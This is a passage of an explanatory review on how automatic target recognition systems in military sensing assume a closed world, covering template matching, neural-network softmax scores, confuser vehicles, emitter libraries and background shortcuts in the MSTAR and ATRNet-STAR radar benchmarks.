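# Closed-world assumptions in automatic target recognition and novelty on the battlefield

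## What automatic target recognition is and what it takes for granted

Automatic target recognition (ATR) is software that detects objects in sensor data and assigns them to target types, with or without a human reviewing the result. Armed forces wanted it because thermal cameras, night-vision devices and radars supply more imagery than soldiers can examine in the time available. *Aided and Automatic Target Recognition* (Ratches, Walters and colleagues, 1997), a review of US Army research, uses the term for a wide range of functions. At the simple end, the software points out a possible target to an observer, and at the other end, a missile recognises, chooses and tracks its own target after launch.

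A recogniser's target library is the set of types it can identify. Older systems store the library as templates, while newer ones encode it in the weights of a trained neural network. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's *Mapping the Development of Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2017) traces the software to the 1970s and finds that it has worked on the same principle ever since. The software checks whether an object's signature, the pattern it leaves in the sensor, matches an entry in the library. The criteria were mostly simple, such as shape and height for tanks, speed or radio emissions for missiles, and sound for submarines.

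### Stages and sensors

Detection first separates a possible object from the background. US Army usage then divides naming the object into three steps, which Ratches and colleagues illustrate with vehicles. Classification distinguishes a tracked vehicle from a wheeled one. Recognition distinguishes a tank from an armoured personnel carrier or a self-propelled gun. Identification gives the exact model, as one might tell a Ford from a Chevrolet. Each step needs a sharper image, so an observer can detect an object well before being able to say what it is. In the late 1950s John Johnson found that a human observer needs a resolution of one line pair (a dark stripe and a bright one) across the object's smallest dimension to detect it, four to recognise it and eight to identify it.

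Researchers now tend to use fewer terms. *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses "detection" for everything up to isolating a target and "classification" for all naming after that. It divides detection into two steps. A quick prescreening discards the parts of a large scene that plainly hold no target, and a slower discrimination step removes false alarms caused by natural clutter. A truck has a good chance of reaching the classifier because it is a compact metal object of roughly the right size, not natural clutter.

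The classifier works on a set of measured features. In early systems, engineers chose features such as the ratio of height to length by hand. An object's measurements place it at a point in a feature space, and developers used typical examples to mark out a region of that space as "target". A neural network learns its own features from labelled images. Either way, the recogniser depends on somebody's decision about which examples are typical.

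The sensor determines what a signature looks like. Synthetic aperture radar (SAR) images the ground from a moving platform, by day or night and through cloud. It records microwave echoes, so a vehicle appears as a cluster of bright points where its surfaces scatter energy back to the antenna, overlaid with a grain called speckle. The image does not look much like a photograph, and people find it hard to interpret. Infrared cameras record heat, so a vehicle that has just been driven and the same vehicle after a cold night can give quite different images. *YOLOatr* (2025) is an example of infrared ATR, aimed at small objects against cluttered backgrounds. Video cameras record reflected light and come closest to what an eye would see, but like the eye, they work poorly in darkness and fog.

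### Cueing an analyst and selecting a target

Recognition software can mark an object and suggest a label to an analyst or gunner, who confirms the label and decides what to do. The same software can also send its output to a weapon, which then attacks. In 2017, SIPRI counted 154 systems with some autonomy in targeting. Fifty used ATR as a decision aid, and 49 could engage a target without an operator's direct involvement. Most of those 49 were defences against projectiles heading for a ship, base or vehicle. The count is nine years old and leaves out guided munitions, so it is probably a poor guide to how many such weapons exist today.

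The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a draft from the expert group in which states discuss lethal autonomous weapon systems at the United Nations, describes such a system as one that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without a human operator intervening in those tasks. The group's chair told the preparatory committee for the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* that the group had adopted its final report, which also contains a characterisation of these systems, by consensus on 4 September 2026. In a session that the United Nations transcribed, the chair clarified that a system still counts as autonomous if a human names a category of targets in advance but the system determines which objects in that category to attack. A commander may therefore order attacks on tanks while the recogniser determines which objects in the field are tanks.

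The same system can be either an autonomous weapon or a decision aid. The American Patriot air-defence system has a manual mode, in which the operator decides whether to engage, and an auto-fire mode, in which the system engages the selected target independently. SIPRI's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting* uses Patriot to argue that the category depends on how a force configures and commands the system. A false identification by an autonomous weapon leads directly to an attack unless something stops it, whereas one by a decision aid does harm only if a human acts on it. However, people who have come to trust a decision aid may approve whatever it proposes.

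### The closed-world assumption

The closed-world assumption is that anything missing from a system's stored knowledge does not exist or need not be considered. The term comes from logic and databases. In *On Closed World Data Bases*, Reiter (1977) asked what a question-answering program should conclude when its database has no entry on the matter. In Reiter's example, if an airline's database has no entry showing that Air Canada flight 103 connects Vancouver with Toulouse, one concludes that it does not.

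A second example brings out how much work the assumption does. A school database lists four teachers, *a*, *b*, *c* and *d*, and records that *a* teaches students *A* and *B*, that *b* teaches *B*, and that *c* teaches *C*. Who does not teach *B*? Strict logic returns nobody, because the database nowhere states that *c* or *d* does not teach *B*; for all it shows, they might. The closed-world assumption returns *c* and *d*. Formally, let DB be the database and let P(t) stand for any simple statement, such as "*c* teaches *B*". The assumption adds to DB the set

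N = { not-P(t) : DB does not prove P(t) }

and takes as true whatever follows from DB and N together. Anything the database cannot prove becomes false.

Reiter had a practical reason for this assumption. Negative facts vastly outnumber positive ones, so it is impractical to store them all, such as every pair of cities with no flight between them. But Reiter stated plainly that the method presumes total knowledge of the domain. It can fail even in theory. If a database records only that *a* or *b* has some property, it cannot prove that either one in particular has it, so the assumption implies that neither does, which contradicts the record.

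Reiter thought that most applications warrant the assumption, and this seems right for an airline, whose list of flights is complete because the airline decides which flights exist. An army's list of vehicles can be incomplete, because the army doesn't decide which vehicles its adversary will field or what nearby civilians will drive.

The assumption also causes fewer problems where people can correct it. Reiter, in *On Reasoning by Default*, groups it with other default conclusions, which hold until a contrary fact turns up. Once a clerk adds flight 103 to the timetable, it no longer follows that there is no such flight. SIPRI found in 2017 that ATR software could not learn new target signatures once deployed, so encounters in the field did not change its library.

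### The closed-set classifier

The machine-learning counterpart of the closed-world assumption is the closed-set classifier, which must assign every input to one of its known classes. Strictly, the classifier is closer to "domain closure", which Reiter (1981) listed as a separate assumption in *Towards a Logical Reconstruction of Database Theory*. Domain closure means that the individuals in the database are all the individuals there are. Similarly, a recogniser trained on a fixed list of classes operates as if those were all the classes there are.

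Suppose the library holds three tanks and nothing else, and a truck drives past. The network computes a score z for each tank and usually converts the scores into probabilities with the softmax function,

p(i) = exp(z(i)) / [exp(z(1)) + exp(z(2)) + exp(z(3))].

If the truck scores 2, 1 and 0, the probabilities are 67, 24 and 9 per cent, and the system reports the first tank. The probabilities must add up to 100 per cent, so nothing is left for "none of these". They also depend only on the differences between scores, so a truck that scored −8, −9 and −10 would produce the same 67, 24 and 9. The 67 per cent means that the truck looks more like the first tank than like the other two, which is no evidence that it is a tank.

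Reiter's database and the closed-set classifier both treat a list as complete, but the database answers "no" when an entry is missing, while the classifier gives an unlisted object one of the listed labels. *Open-Set Automatic Target Recognition* (Safaei, VS and colleagues, 2022), a study by Johns Hopkins University and the US Army Research Laboratory, describes this as a major challenge for ATR based on neural networks, because the classifier has never been trained on unknown objects and gives them known labels with high confidence. A developer can set a minimum score and have the system ignore anything below it, which helps to the extent that unlisted objects such as trucks score lower than listed ones such as tanks.

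### Four assumptions

Writers on machine learning define a closed world differently. For Safaei and colleagues, it means that only the classes seen in training will appear. *Novel Class Discovery* (2023), an introduction to methods for finding new classes, uses a wider definition, in which every test input comes from the same distribution as the training data. This also rules out changes in how the known classes look and where they appear. Using target recognition in a weapon further assumes that what the sensor records is a guide to whether an attack would be lawful, which neither definition covers. Each of these three assumptions fails under a different kind of novelty.

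The truck breaks the assumption that the list of classes is complete. So does any other object whose class was absent from training, such as a vehicle the adversary has just introduced, something welded together in a workshop, or a tractor. The lists in public datasets can be short. MSTAR, an American collection of SAR vehicle images from 1995 that became a standard benchmark, covers ten types. ATRNet-STAR, the largest open SAR vehicle collection in Zhou and colleagues' table, covers 40. Armed forces may well hold longer libraries in secret. A longer list makes a gap less likely, but nobody can tell from the list alone whether anything is missing.

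Even when a vehicle's type is in the library, the recogniser depends on the vehicle looking as it did in training. A vehicle of a known class can still be novel in appearance if the crew turns the turret, bolts on extra equipment or hangs a camouflage net over the hull, or if the sensor views it from another direction. SAR is especially sensitive to viewing direction. Zhou and colleagues explain that even fairly small changes in the angle can alter which parts of a vehicle dominate the echo, so that images of one type become less alike and different types become harder to separate.

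The third assumption is that the surroundings match those in the training data. New terrain, weather or background clutter can violate it even when the vehicle is unchanged. Ratches and colleagues list weather, season, time of day and geographic location among the things that change an image, and attribute much of the difficulty of predicting an ATR system's performance to this variability. The assumption can also fail less visibly, because a network may learn correlations that hold only within one dataset. If every tank in the training images stood on the mown grass of a test range, the network may partly rely on the grass to recognize a tank.

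The remaining assumption is that an object's appearance, or a person's behaviour, shows its military status. International humanitarian law requires the parties to a conflict to distinguish combatants from civilians and military objectives from civilian objects, and to direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives. The GGE on LAWS applies this duty of distinction to autonomous weapons in its draft text.

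Some objects, such as tanks, warships and military radars, are military by nature, and appearance is a fairly good guide to identifying them. Others become military objectives through their use, purpose or location. *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), from the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), gives the example of a civilian bus that carried soldiers for a time and then went back to carrying only civilians. The bus looks the same throughout, so a recogniser could label it correctly every time without helping to determine whether it is a military objective. Partly for this reason, the ICRC wants states to restrict autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature. Even for those objects, a correct label is not always enough, because SIPRI found that existing systems could not evaluate whether a detected target had surrendered.

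When the potential target is a person, the inference often relies on behaviour. SIPRI describes decision-support systems that propose a person as a potential target because data on their daily habits correlate with the habits of other suspects. Unforeseen civilian activity makes this inference unreliable. For example, families might leave a besieged town at night in a column, with their headlights off because they fear an air attack. Each car would be of a familiar type on a familiar road, so even a recogniser that rejected every unknown vehicle would not reject any of them.

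## How a target is matched to a library

What a recogniser does with a truck that isn't in its library depends largely on how it compares images with the library. A well-documented example is Semi-Automated IMINT (image intelligence) Processing, or SAIP, a 1990s project of the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) to help analysts search SAR images for military vehicles. *The Automatic Target-Recognition System in SAIP* (Novak, Owirka and colleagues, 1997) describes the recogniser that Lincoln Laboratory, a research centre of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, developed for the project. At the time, seven analysts and a supervisor typically needed about thirty minutes to produce a target report. With SAIP, two analysts and a supervisor could produce one within five minutes of receiving the data. SAIP proposed a label and displayed the image beside the best-matching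 library entries, and the analysts decided what the vehicle was.

### From a bright spot to a candidate

The first step looks for bright spots, because metal vehicles reflect radar strongly. In 1995 Novak, Halversen and colleagues, in *Effects of Polarization and Resolution*, set out the rule for an earlier Lincoln system. The detector takes one cell of the image, with brightness x, and measures the average brightness m and the standard deviation s of the cells in a frame around it. It marks the cell as a possible target if

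(x − m) / s > K,

where K is a constant that the developer chooses. A gap between the cell and the frame keeps the vehicle's own reflections out of the background estimate. In the SAIP test K was 3.5, so if the surrounding ground averaged −10 decibels with a standard deviation of 2, a cell had to be brighter than −3 decibels. This setting found 95 per cent of the test vehicles. It also picked out 905 other objects in 30 square kilometres of terrain.

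The software then groups neighbouring bright cells and cuts out a small image, called a chip, around each group. A filter measures features of the object in the chip, such as its diameter and how much of it is very bright, and computes how far these lie from the features of typical targets. The 1995 system used the distance

d = (1/n) (X − M)ᵀ S⁻¹ (X − M),

where X holds the n measurements, M holds their averages over the training targets, and S (the covariance matrix) records how much the targets vary. With diameter as the only feature, an average of 8 metres and a standard deviation of 1 metre, an object 20 metres across would be 12 standard deviations away and have a distance of 144. The filter discards objects whose distance is too large.

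SAIP's test combined a distance of this kind with a second score based on the brightness in rings around the chip's centre. With the detection rate held at 90 per cent, the two scores together removed 875 of the 905 false objects. This is a good result against clutter, but in the 1995 article, rejecting trucks and other vehicles that resemble targets is a task for the classifier.

### Seventy-two templates per vehicle

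SAIP's classifier held 72 templates for each target, one for every 5 degrees of a full circle. Each template was an average picture of the vehicle from about that angle. Lincoln's 1995 recipe was to average five consecutive images, taken one degree apart, after subtracting the brightness of the background. The classifier subtracts the background from the new chip in the same way and computes the mean squared error

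e = (1/N) Σ (Rᵢ − Tᵢ)²,

where Rᵢ and Tᵢ are the brightness of pixel i in the template and in the chip, and N is the number of pixels. It also slides the template a little in each direction, in case the chip is slightly off centre, and keeps the smallest error. The lowest error over all 72 angles becomes the vehicle's score, so the classifier need not know in advance which way the vehicle is facing.

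Suppose each template had only three pixels, with the values 10, 2 and −3 for vehicle A and 4, 8 and −3 for vehicle B. A chip with the values 9, 4 and −3 has a mean squared error of 1.7 against A and 13.7 against B, so A is the better match. A chip with the values 0, 0 and 10 has an error of 91 against A and 83 against B, so B is the better match even though the chip fits both templates very poorly.

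The 1995 system handled the second case by setting a maximum error and labelling the object "clutter" if no template's error fell below it. SAIP had a similar outcome called "unknown", but the 1997 article does not give the rule for assigning it. With a maximum of 5 in the three-pixel example, the first chip would be labelled vehicle A and the second unknown. This works because a perfect match always has an error of zero, so a large error shows that even the best match is bad.

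Searching every template was slow, especially after SAIP sharpened the images with superresolution. Lincoln therefore added a quick first pass on unsharpened images, which picked the five most likely types and estimated the vehicle's orientation. The slower comparison then searched only those. This made classification about thirty times faster, and the share of correct answers fell only from 73.4 to 70.0 per cent. The quick pass ranked the correct type first just 47.8 per cent of the time, but had it among the top five 95.4 per cent of the time. If the vehicle is a truck that isn't in the library, the second pass still compares it with the five listed types it most resembles, and only the rejection rule can prevent it from being identified as one of them.

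### Ten listed vehicles and two confusers

Novak and colleagues tested the classifier on 18 vehicles that a radar had imaged in 1995 at Redstone Arsenal in Alabama. Ten went into the library, including the T72 tank and the M113 armoured personnel carrier. Six more were other examples of types in the library, used to test whether the classifier could recognise a T72 other than the one it had templates of. The last two were confusers, objects outside the library that resemble something in it, and the classifier was supposed to label them "unknown". They were the HMMWV, a light American military vehicle, and the M35, a larger cargo truck.

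| Image resolution | HMMWV: "unknown" (of 244) | HMMWV: "M113" | HMMWV: another listed type | M35: "unknown" (of 255) | Correct answers, whole test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 m | 187 | 37 | 20 | 251 | 93.9% |
| 0.5 m | 61 | 115 | 68 | 242 | 84.1% |
| 1.0 m | 22 | 145 | 77 | 175 | 45.4% |

With the sharpest images, the classifier rejected about three-quarters of the HMMWV images. At 0.5-metre resolution, it mislabelled three-quarters of them as vehicles in its library, most often the M113. Labelling an unknown object as a known target is called a false acceptance. The HMMWV and M113 are both a little under 5 metres long, which probably explains much of the confusion, since a coarse image shows little besides an object's size and a few bright points.

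The overall score of 84.1 per cent barely reflects this, because most of the test images showed listed vehicles and the M35 was easy to reject. Novak and colleagues concluded that a resolution of 0.5 metres or better was enough for reliable classification of this set of targets. At 0.5 metres, the classifier would have rejected 95 per cent of the confuser images if the M35 had been the only confuser, but only 25 per cent if the HMMWV had been. A rejection rate therefore depends on the confusers as well as the classifier, and it is hard to know which confusers will appear on a battlefield.

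Superresolution helped, but not enough to make coarse images reliable. When Novak and colleagues sharpened the 0.3-metre images, the number of HMMWV images classified as unknown rose from 187 to 223. Sharpening the 1.0-metre images raised that number from 22 to 93, but 101 were still classified as M113s.

The classifier also made the opposite error, false rejection, by calling known targets unknown. One of the test T72s had fuel drums on its rear, unlike the T72 in the library, and at 0.3 metres the classifier called it unknown in 39 of 255 images. Another T72 lacked side skirts, and the classifier called it unknown in only 4 of 251 images.

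A lower maximum error would have rejected more HMMWVs, but it would also have rejected more T72s with fuel drums. The mean squared error measures how much a chip differs from a template, but not the cause of the difference, so extra equipment on a tank can produce the same value as an entirely different vehicle.

Adding the HMMWV to the library would have solved the problem for that vehicle, and libraries did grow. *Performance of a 20-target MSE classifier* (Novak, Owirka and Brower, 1998) reports that an enhanced SAIP had to recognise 20 targets instead of ten. But each new entry gives vehicles still missing from the library another template to match by accident.

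### A neural network's scores

A neural network stores its library in its weights, so it has no template to display beside the image. *SAR-ATR Using EO-based Deep Networks* (Kreucher, 2023) applied such networks, designed for ordinary photographs, to ten classes of vehicle in SAR images.

Such a network passes the chip through layers of filters, which turn the pixels into a list of feature values h. The last layer holds a set of weights w(k) and a constant b(k) for each class k, and computes the score

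z(k) = w(k)·h + b(k).

A class's score is high when the chip has the features that training linked to that class. *Making Sigmoid-MSE Great Again* (2024) describes softmax, the function applied earlier to the three tanks, as the conventional way to turn such scores into probabilities. Softmax depends only on the differences between scores, because adding a constant c to every score multiplies the numerator and denominator of its formula by exp(c), which cancels. Scores of 12, 8 and 7 therefore give the first class the same probability, 97.6 per cent, as scores of 2, −2 and −3. Softmax thus discards any evidence in the scores that no class fits well.

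In the three-pixel example, if the classifier used the negative of each error as its score, the second chip would score −91 for vehicle A and −83 for vehicle B. Softmax would then give B a probability of 99.97 per cent, even though the chip looks like neither vehicle. The maximum error would have rejected the chip because even its smaller error is 83, but softmax uses only the difference of 8 between the scores.

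The usual training objective, cross-entropy, also depends only on differences between scores. It penalises the network by −log p(correct), which equals log Σ exp(z(k) − z(correct)), so it does not directly reward high scores on familiar vehicles or low scores on unfamiliar ones. The overall level of the scores may still carry some information in practice, and some modern rejection methods use it.

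*Making Sigmoid-MSE Great Again* tests an alternative, the sigmoid function 1 / (1 + exp(−z)), which converts each score separately. Scores of 12, 8 and 7 all become more than 99.9 per cent, while 2, −2 and −3 become 88, 12 and 5 per cent. The outputs need not add up to 100 per cent, so they can all be low. However, the paper focuses on accuracy and noisy data, and the sigmoid does not guarantee that an unlisted truck will score low.

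*Next-Gen SAR ATR* (Bray and Erteza, 2021) describes an example of forced choice from Sandia National Laboratories, an American government research centre. The researchers trained a network on nine vehicle types and natural clutter, with "target" and "clutter" as the only possible answers. When they tested it on 274 images of a tenth vehicle, the D7 bulldozer, which was absent from training, it labelled all of them "target". This was a success for the experiment's purpose, because this stage only had to remove natural clutter and a later stage would identify the vehicle. The same result would be disastrous in a weapon that treated "target" as permission to attack.

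Template matchers can also force a choice if their designers leave out the rejection rule. Verbout, Irving and Hanes wrote in *Improving a Template-Based Classifier in a SAR Automatic Target Recognition System* (1993) that the designers of a classifier assume each input belongs to "one and only one category from a predetermined set". Yet the Lincoln system they were improving also had a "none-of-the-above" category for man-made clutter, evidently because its engineers knew the assumption was false.

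### Predicting a signature from a model

Templates are also limited to the conditions under which somebody collected images. Lincoln's early classifier chose its template by the direction from which the radar viewed the vehicle. But a SAR image also depends on the aircraft's direction of flight relative to that line of sight. Verbout and colleagues simulated three images of an M48 tank from one viewing direction with three different directions of flight, and the images looked very different. A classifier could therefore fail to recognise a tank even if it had a template of that tank from the same viewing direction.

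Storing images for the missing flight directions would have made the library roughly ten times larger. Verbout and colleagues instead stored a three-dimensional map of the tank's reflecting points for each viewing direction. From this map, the software could calculate the image the radar should produce on its actual flight path.

DARPA and the US Air Force took the idea further in their Moving and Stationary Target Acquisition and Recognition (MSTAR) programme, which also produced the benchmark images. The case for it rests on the number of combinations a library would otherwise have to store. With 72 viewing angles, ten heights of the radar above the horizon, 36 turret positions, and fuel drums and skirts each on or off, one tank would need 103,680 templates, not counting views partly blocked by a wall. Keydel, Lee and Moore (1996) argue in *MSTAR extended operating conditions* that a system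 that stores measured examples can handle only the situations in its database, whereas a predictive model can adjust to a new situation without retraining.

MSTAR's recogniser began with a computer-aided design model of each vehicle. It predicted features from this model and compared them with features in the image, according to *Reasoning support and uncertainty prediction in model-based vision SAR ATR* (Keydel, Williams and colleagues, 1999). *Moving and stationary target acquisition and recognition (MSTAR) model-based automatic target recognition* (Diemunsch and Wissinger, 1998) calls the steps predict, extract, match and search. The system might start with the hypothesis that an object is a T72 facing the radar with its turret forward. It predicts how such a tank would look, extracts the corresponding features from the image, and measures how well they agree. The search module then selects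 what to try next, perhaps the same tank with its turret turned, and determines when to stop and report either a target type or clutter. *MSTAR's extensible search engine and model-based inferencing toolkit* (Wissinger, Ristroph and colleagues, 1999) reports that by 1999 the problem had grown to 30 target types, with up to 30 per cent of a vehicle hidden from view.

This flexibility helps a great deal with a known vehicle in an unfamiliar state, such as the T72 with fuel drums. It helps much less with an unknown vehicle, because the search can only propose vehicles that somebody has already modeled. It may even do some harm, because a system that can turn the turret, add equipment and hide part of the hull has more ways to make a wrong vehicle fit.

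Sandia later combined the two approaches by making templates from radar images simulated with CAD models. Bray and Erteza describe a demonstrator for the US Army that could identify 34 military ground vehicles and needed no real images for training. They also list the F-35 among the aircraft on which Sandia had field-tested its recognisers, so template matching continued after SAIP.

*Multinomial Pattern Matching* (Richards, 2020) describes a method that sorts the pixels of a chip into bands from dimmest to brightest. Each template then assigns every pixel a penalty according to how unusual its band is for that vehicle at that angle. The software scales the total so that a listed vehicle should score around 0, with a standard deviation of 1, while other objects should score far higher. It rejects any score above a chosen threshold. Richards emphasises that each template describes a type's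 own attributes, which is the information softmax discards, rather than its differences from other types.

Richards tested the method with four vehicles in the library and one confuser, the ZSU-23 anti-aircraft gun. It rejected 90.8 per cent of the ZSU-23 images. But it named the vehicle in only 51.6 per cent of the images of vehicles in the library, and rejected the rest. Of the names it gave, 89.1 per cent were correct. Richards considers this trade-off normal for defence users, who will accept many missed targets in exchange for few false alarms.

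A recogniser that rejects 90.8 per cent of confusers can still give most of its labels to confusers if they greatly outnumber targets. Bray and Erteza note that a recogniser cannot calculate its confidence correctly without knowing the ratio of targets to confusers. In Richards's test, the software named 51.6 per cent of targets and 9.2 per cent of confusers. If the two were equally common, about 85 per cent of the objects it named would be real targets. With twenty confusers for every target, the figure would be about 22 per cent, even if the software still named the same percentage of each.

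### Radar emissions and sounds

Some weapons match a signal instead of an image. An anti-radiation missile homes on a radar's transmissions, and the Israeli Harpy, a drone that carries a warhead, searches an area for such transmissions and dives on their source. An emitter library describes each radar by properties such as its frequency, the length of its pulses and the interval between them. These values have to be ranges because equipment varies and many radars can change their settings.

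Suppose the library entry for an air-defence radar covers frequencies from 2.9 to 3.1 gigahertz and pulses 900 to 1,100 microseconds apart. A signal at 3.0 gigahertz with pulses 1,000 microseconds apart matches. If the crew switches to a mode with pulses 400 microseconds apart, the signal no longer matches, although the radar is the same. Armed forces have good reason to save such modes for wartime, because an adversary cannot record them before the radar transmits them.

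The matching rule determines how a system treats an unlisted emission. Under a strict rule, the signal counts as unknown. A weapon that ignores unknown signals will not attack the source, which spares a civilian transmitter but also leaves a new air-defence radar working. A warning receiver on an aircraft can display the signal as unknown and let the crew judge it. Under a looser rule that picks the nearest entry, the signal gets a listed name, much as the HMMWV was labelled an M113. Merchant ships carry navigation radars in the same band as the air-defence radar in this example, so a loose enough rule could lead a weapon to treat a ship as a target.

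Even a correct match identifies only the transmitter, not what carries it. Warships often use commercial navigation radars, so a library entry for such a radar would match a frigate and a freighter equally well.

Acoustic libraries work similarly. A ship's propeller produces a tone whose frequency is the number of blades multiplied by the revolutions per second, so a five-bladed propeller turning twice a second produces a 10-hertz tone. Engines, gears and pumps add other tones. If a trawler's propeller produces the same 10-hertz tone as a submarine's, the classifier has to use the other sounds to tell them apart. The US Navy's CAPTOR, a Cold War mine that contained a torpedo, used sound to detect submarines and let surface ships pass. Sound signatures change with speed, damage and the state of the water, so a submarine with a bent propeller blade may not match its own library entry.

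## Known vehicles seen from new angles and in new surroundings

A recogniser can fail on a vehicle that is in its library, as SAIP's did in some images of the T72 with fuel drums. A new viewing angle or a different kind of terrain can also cause it to fail. Both are hard to avoid in war because an army cannot collect images of its adversary's vehicles from every direction and in every place it might meet them. Researchers have mostly studied the problem with a single collection of images, which for a long time made it look smaller than it is.

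### The MSTAR benchmark

The public MSTAR images show ten vehicles. Eight are Soviet-designed armoured vehicles, including the T62 and T72 tanks, and the other two are a ZIL131 truck and a D7 bulldozer. Each vehicle sits at the centre of its image, and the radar imaged it from all sides at intervals of about one degree.

Standard operating conditions are test conditions close to those of training. For MSTAR, this usually means training on images taken at a depression angle (the angle of the radar's line of sight below the horizontal) of 17 degrees and testing on images taken at 15 degrees. Extended operating conditions differ from training in angle, configuration, scene or sensor. MSTAR has limited data for testing these. In the set most researchers use, only three of the ten vehicles also have images at 30 and 45 degrees, and researchers often simulate other difficulties by adding noise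 or blanking out part of the image. Kechagias-Stamatis and Aouf (2020), in *Automatic Target Recognition on Synthetic Aperture Radar Imagery*, count more than 33 versions of the extended test, so two papers that report results under "extended conditions" may have tested quite different things.

Deep networks now score about 99 per cent under MSTAR's standard conditions. *ATRNet-STAR* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) finds that more than half of SAR ATR studies still rely on MSTAR, so this figure has shaped the field's view of its progress. But the test is easy, because the training and test images show the same individual vehicles at angles two degrees apart, and most of the public images come from one location. Developers can also see the test images while they design their systems. A network could score well by memorising those vehicles or the ground they stood on.

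### Recognising the ground instead of the vehicle

The ground ought to carry no information about a vehicle's type, but in MSTAR it does. Li, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Discovering and Explaining the Non-Causality of Deep Learning in SAR ATR*, trace this partly to brightness. They measure the signal-to-clutter ratio,

SCR = 20 log₁₀ (average brightness of the vehicle / average brightness of the ground),

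so a vehicle four times as bright as the ground around it has a ratio of about 12 decibels. In MSTAR the ratio varies from one vehicle type to another, but for any given type it is much the same in training and test images. All the scenes are flat grassland, but the height, density and wetness of the grass affect its echo. A network can therefore learn that a certain brightness of grass goes with a certain vehicle.

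Li and colleagues measured how much networks use the ground by calculating Shapley values, which are used in game theory to divide a joint result among its contributors. The method blanks out parts of an image, restores them one at a time, and records how much each part raises the correct answer's score, averaged over every possible order. For example, if the correct answer scores 0 with everything blank, 6 with only the vehicle visible, 4 with only the ground visible and 8 with both, the ground adds 4 when restored first and 2 when restored second. Its value is therefore 3, and the vehicle's value is 5.

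Li and colleagues divided each image into vehicle, shadow and ground, and measured how much eight networks relied on each. The ground's share was between 27 and 50 per cent. The most accurate network, which scored 98.2 per cent on the test set, also relied most on the ground, and only 27 per cent on the vehicle. When Li and colleagues randomised the signal-to-clutter ratio during training, the networks relied less on the ground, but the larger ones still used its texture.

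In *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, Shaya (2026) tested the reliance on background more directly by removing the vehicle and measuring the remaining accuracy. The experiments used ConvNeXt-Small, a modern network first trained on ordinary photographs, and each result is an average over three training runs. In one version, Shaya set the pixels in a square around the vehicle to zero in both the training and the test images. In another, Shaya kept only the square visible.

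MSTAR images are 128 pixels across, so blanking out a central 96-pixel square leaves a frame 16 pixels wide. From that frame alone, the network identified the vehicle correctly 73.3 per cent of the time, against 10 per cent for random guessing. Accuracy was almost the same, 74.9 per cent, with a 64-pixel square, so the useful information is spread across the ground rather than concentrated beside the vehicle.

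Accuracy was 98.5 per cent with only the central square visible, compared with 99.1 per cent for the whole image. The network can recognise the vehicles without most of the background, but it also gets most answers right when the vehicles are absent, so the standard score does not show which it is relying on. Dong, Han and colleagues (2023), in *Background Debiased SAR Target Recognition via Causal Interventional Regularizer*, found that two older networks became less accurate on MSTAR as more ground was left visible. Whether the background helps or hurts on this benchmark probably depends on the network and its training.

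### Forty civilian vehicles in five scenes

Liu and colleagues, at China's National University of Defense Technology, built ATRNet-STAR to replace MSTAR. It covers 13 cars, 8 buses and vans, 15 trucks and 4 special-purpose vehicles. A drone carried the radar over a city, a factory site, woodland, sandstone and bare soil, at depression angles of 15, 30, 45 and 60 degrees. Trees and buildings partly hide some vehicles, and vehicles are not always in the centre of the image. ATRNet-STAR contains no military vehicles, so scores on it do not carry over directly to tanks, but it allows much harder tests of angle and surroundings than MSTAR does.

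Liu and colleagues compared ten methods, and the best scored 96.4 per cent in the standard test, which divides the images at random. When they trained on the two open scenes and tested on the city, factory and woodland, the best score was 33.6 per cent, from a method that had also learned to separate the vehicle from the background during training. In another test, the training images showed vehicles facing only within a 60-degree sector, and the best score on the remaining directions was 29.0 per cent. Switching to a different radar band lowered the best score far less, to 89.2 per cent.

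Shaya then repeated the masking experiment on ATRNet-STAR. The table gives accuracy in per cent. "Mixed scenes" refers to the random division, and "new scenes" refers to training on open ground and testing in the city, factory and woodland.

| What the network received | MSTAR | ATRNet-STAR, mixed scenes | ATRNet-STAR, new scenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole image | 99.1 | 90.8 | 22.8 |
| Background only | 73.3 | 63.3 | 6.9 |
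| Vehicle only | 98.5 | 87.3 | 30.8 |
| Random guessing | 10.0 | 2.5 | 2.5 |

Collecting images in several scenes did not remove the shortcut. Because the random division puts images from every scene into both the training and the test set, the network could still get 63.3 per cent right with a blank square in place of the vehicle. The vehicle's position in the image might explain part of this, so Shaya also trained a network on the position of the square alone. It scored only 5.2 per cent.

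In new scenes, hiding the background raised accuracy from 22.8 per cent with the whole image to 30.8 per cent. Accuracy improved in the city, the factory and the woodland. This is good evidence that the network had learned misleading associations with the ground.

But these associations explain only part of the drop. Accuracy on held-out images from the training scenes was 96.8 per cent, so the change of scene lowered accuracy by 74 percentage points, and hiding the background recovered 8 of them. Some harmful background remained visible, because Shaya's "vehicle only" square is 80 pixels wide and the typical vehicle fits in a box of 45 by 45 pixels, which leaves more than two-thirds of the square showing ground or nearby objects. The surroundings also change the vehicle's own echo. Liu and colleagues show that a building's shadow can hide part of a vehicle and that the echo from a nearby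 tree can fall on top of it. Cropping the image more tightly would not undo either effect.

Shaya found that SARATR-X relied on the background more than ConvNeXt did, despite having been trained on about 180,000 SAR images. SARATR-X is a foundation model for SAR, meaning a network trained on a large general collection of images so that others can adapt it to particular tasks. In training, it had to reconstruct hidden parts of images. With the vehicle removed, it scored 79.2 per cent on MSTAR and 67.5 per cent on ATRNet-STAR's mixed scenes, 4 to 6 points more than ConvNeXt, although the two networks scored almost equally on whole images. Shaya suggests that learning to reconstruct SAR images teaches a network a lot about the texture of terrain, but did not test this.

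In Shaya's tests on new scenes, SARATR-X scored 16.8 per cent and ConvNeXt 22.8. Liu and colleagues had found the opposite order, with 19.5 per cent for SARATR-X and 16.5 for ConvNeXt, so the ranking seems to depend on training details. Both networks did badly in both studies. Shaya tested only one foundation model with one training method, and others might rely less on the background.

### The cost of a gap in viewing angle

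Shaya's second experiment changed the depression angle. Adding an angle to a training set usually adds images too, which makes it hard to tell whether the new angle or the extra images helped. Shaya therefore trained every network on 230 images per vehicle type, divided equally among its training angles, and tested it only at angles left out of its training set. With four angles available, there were 14 possible training sets.

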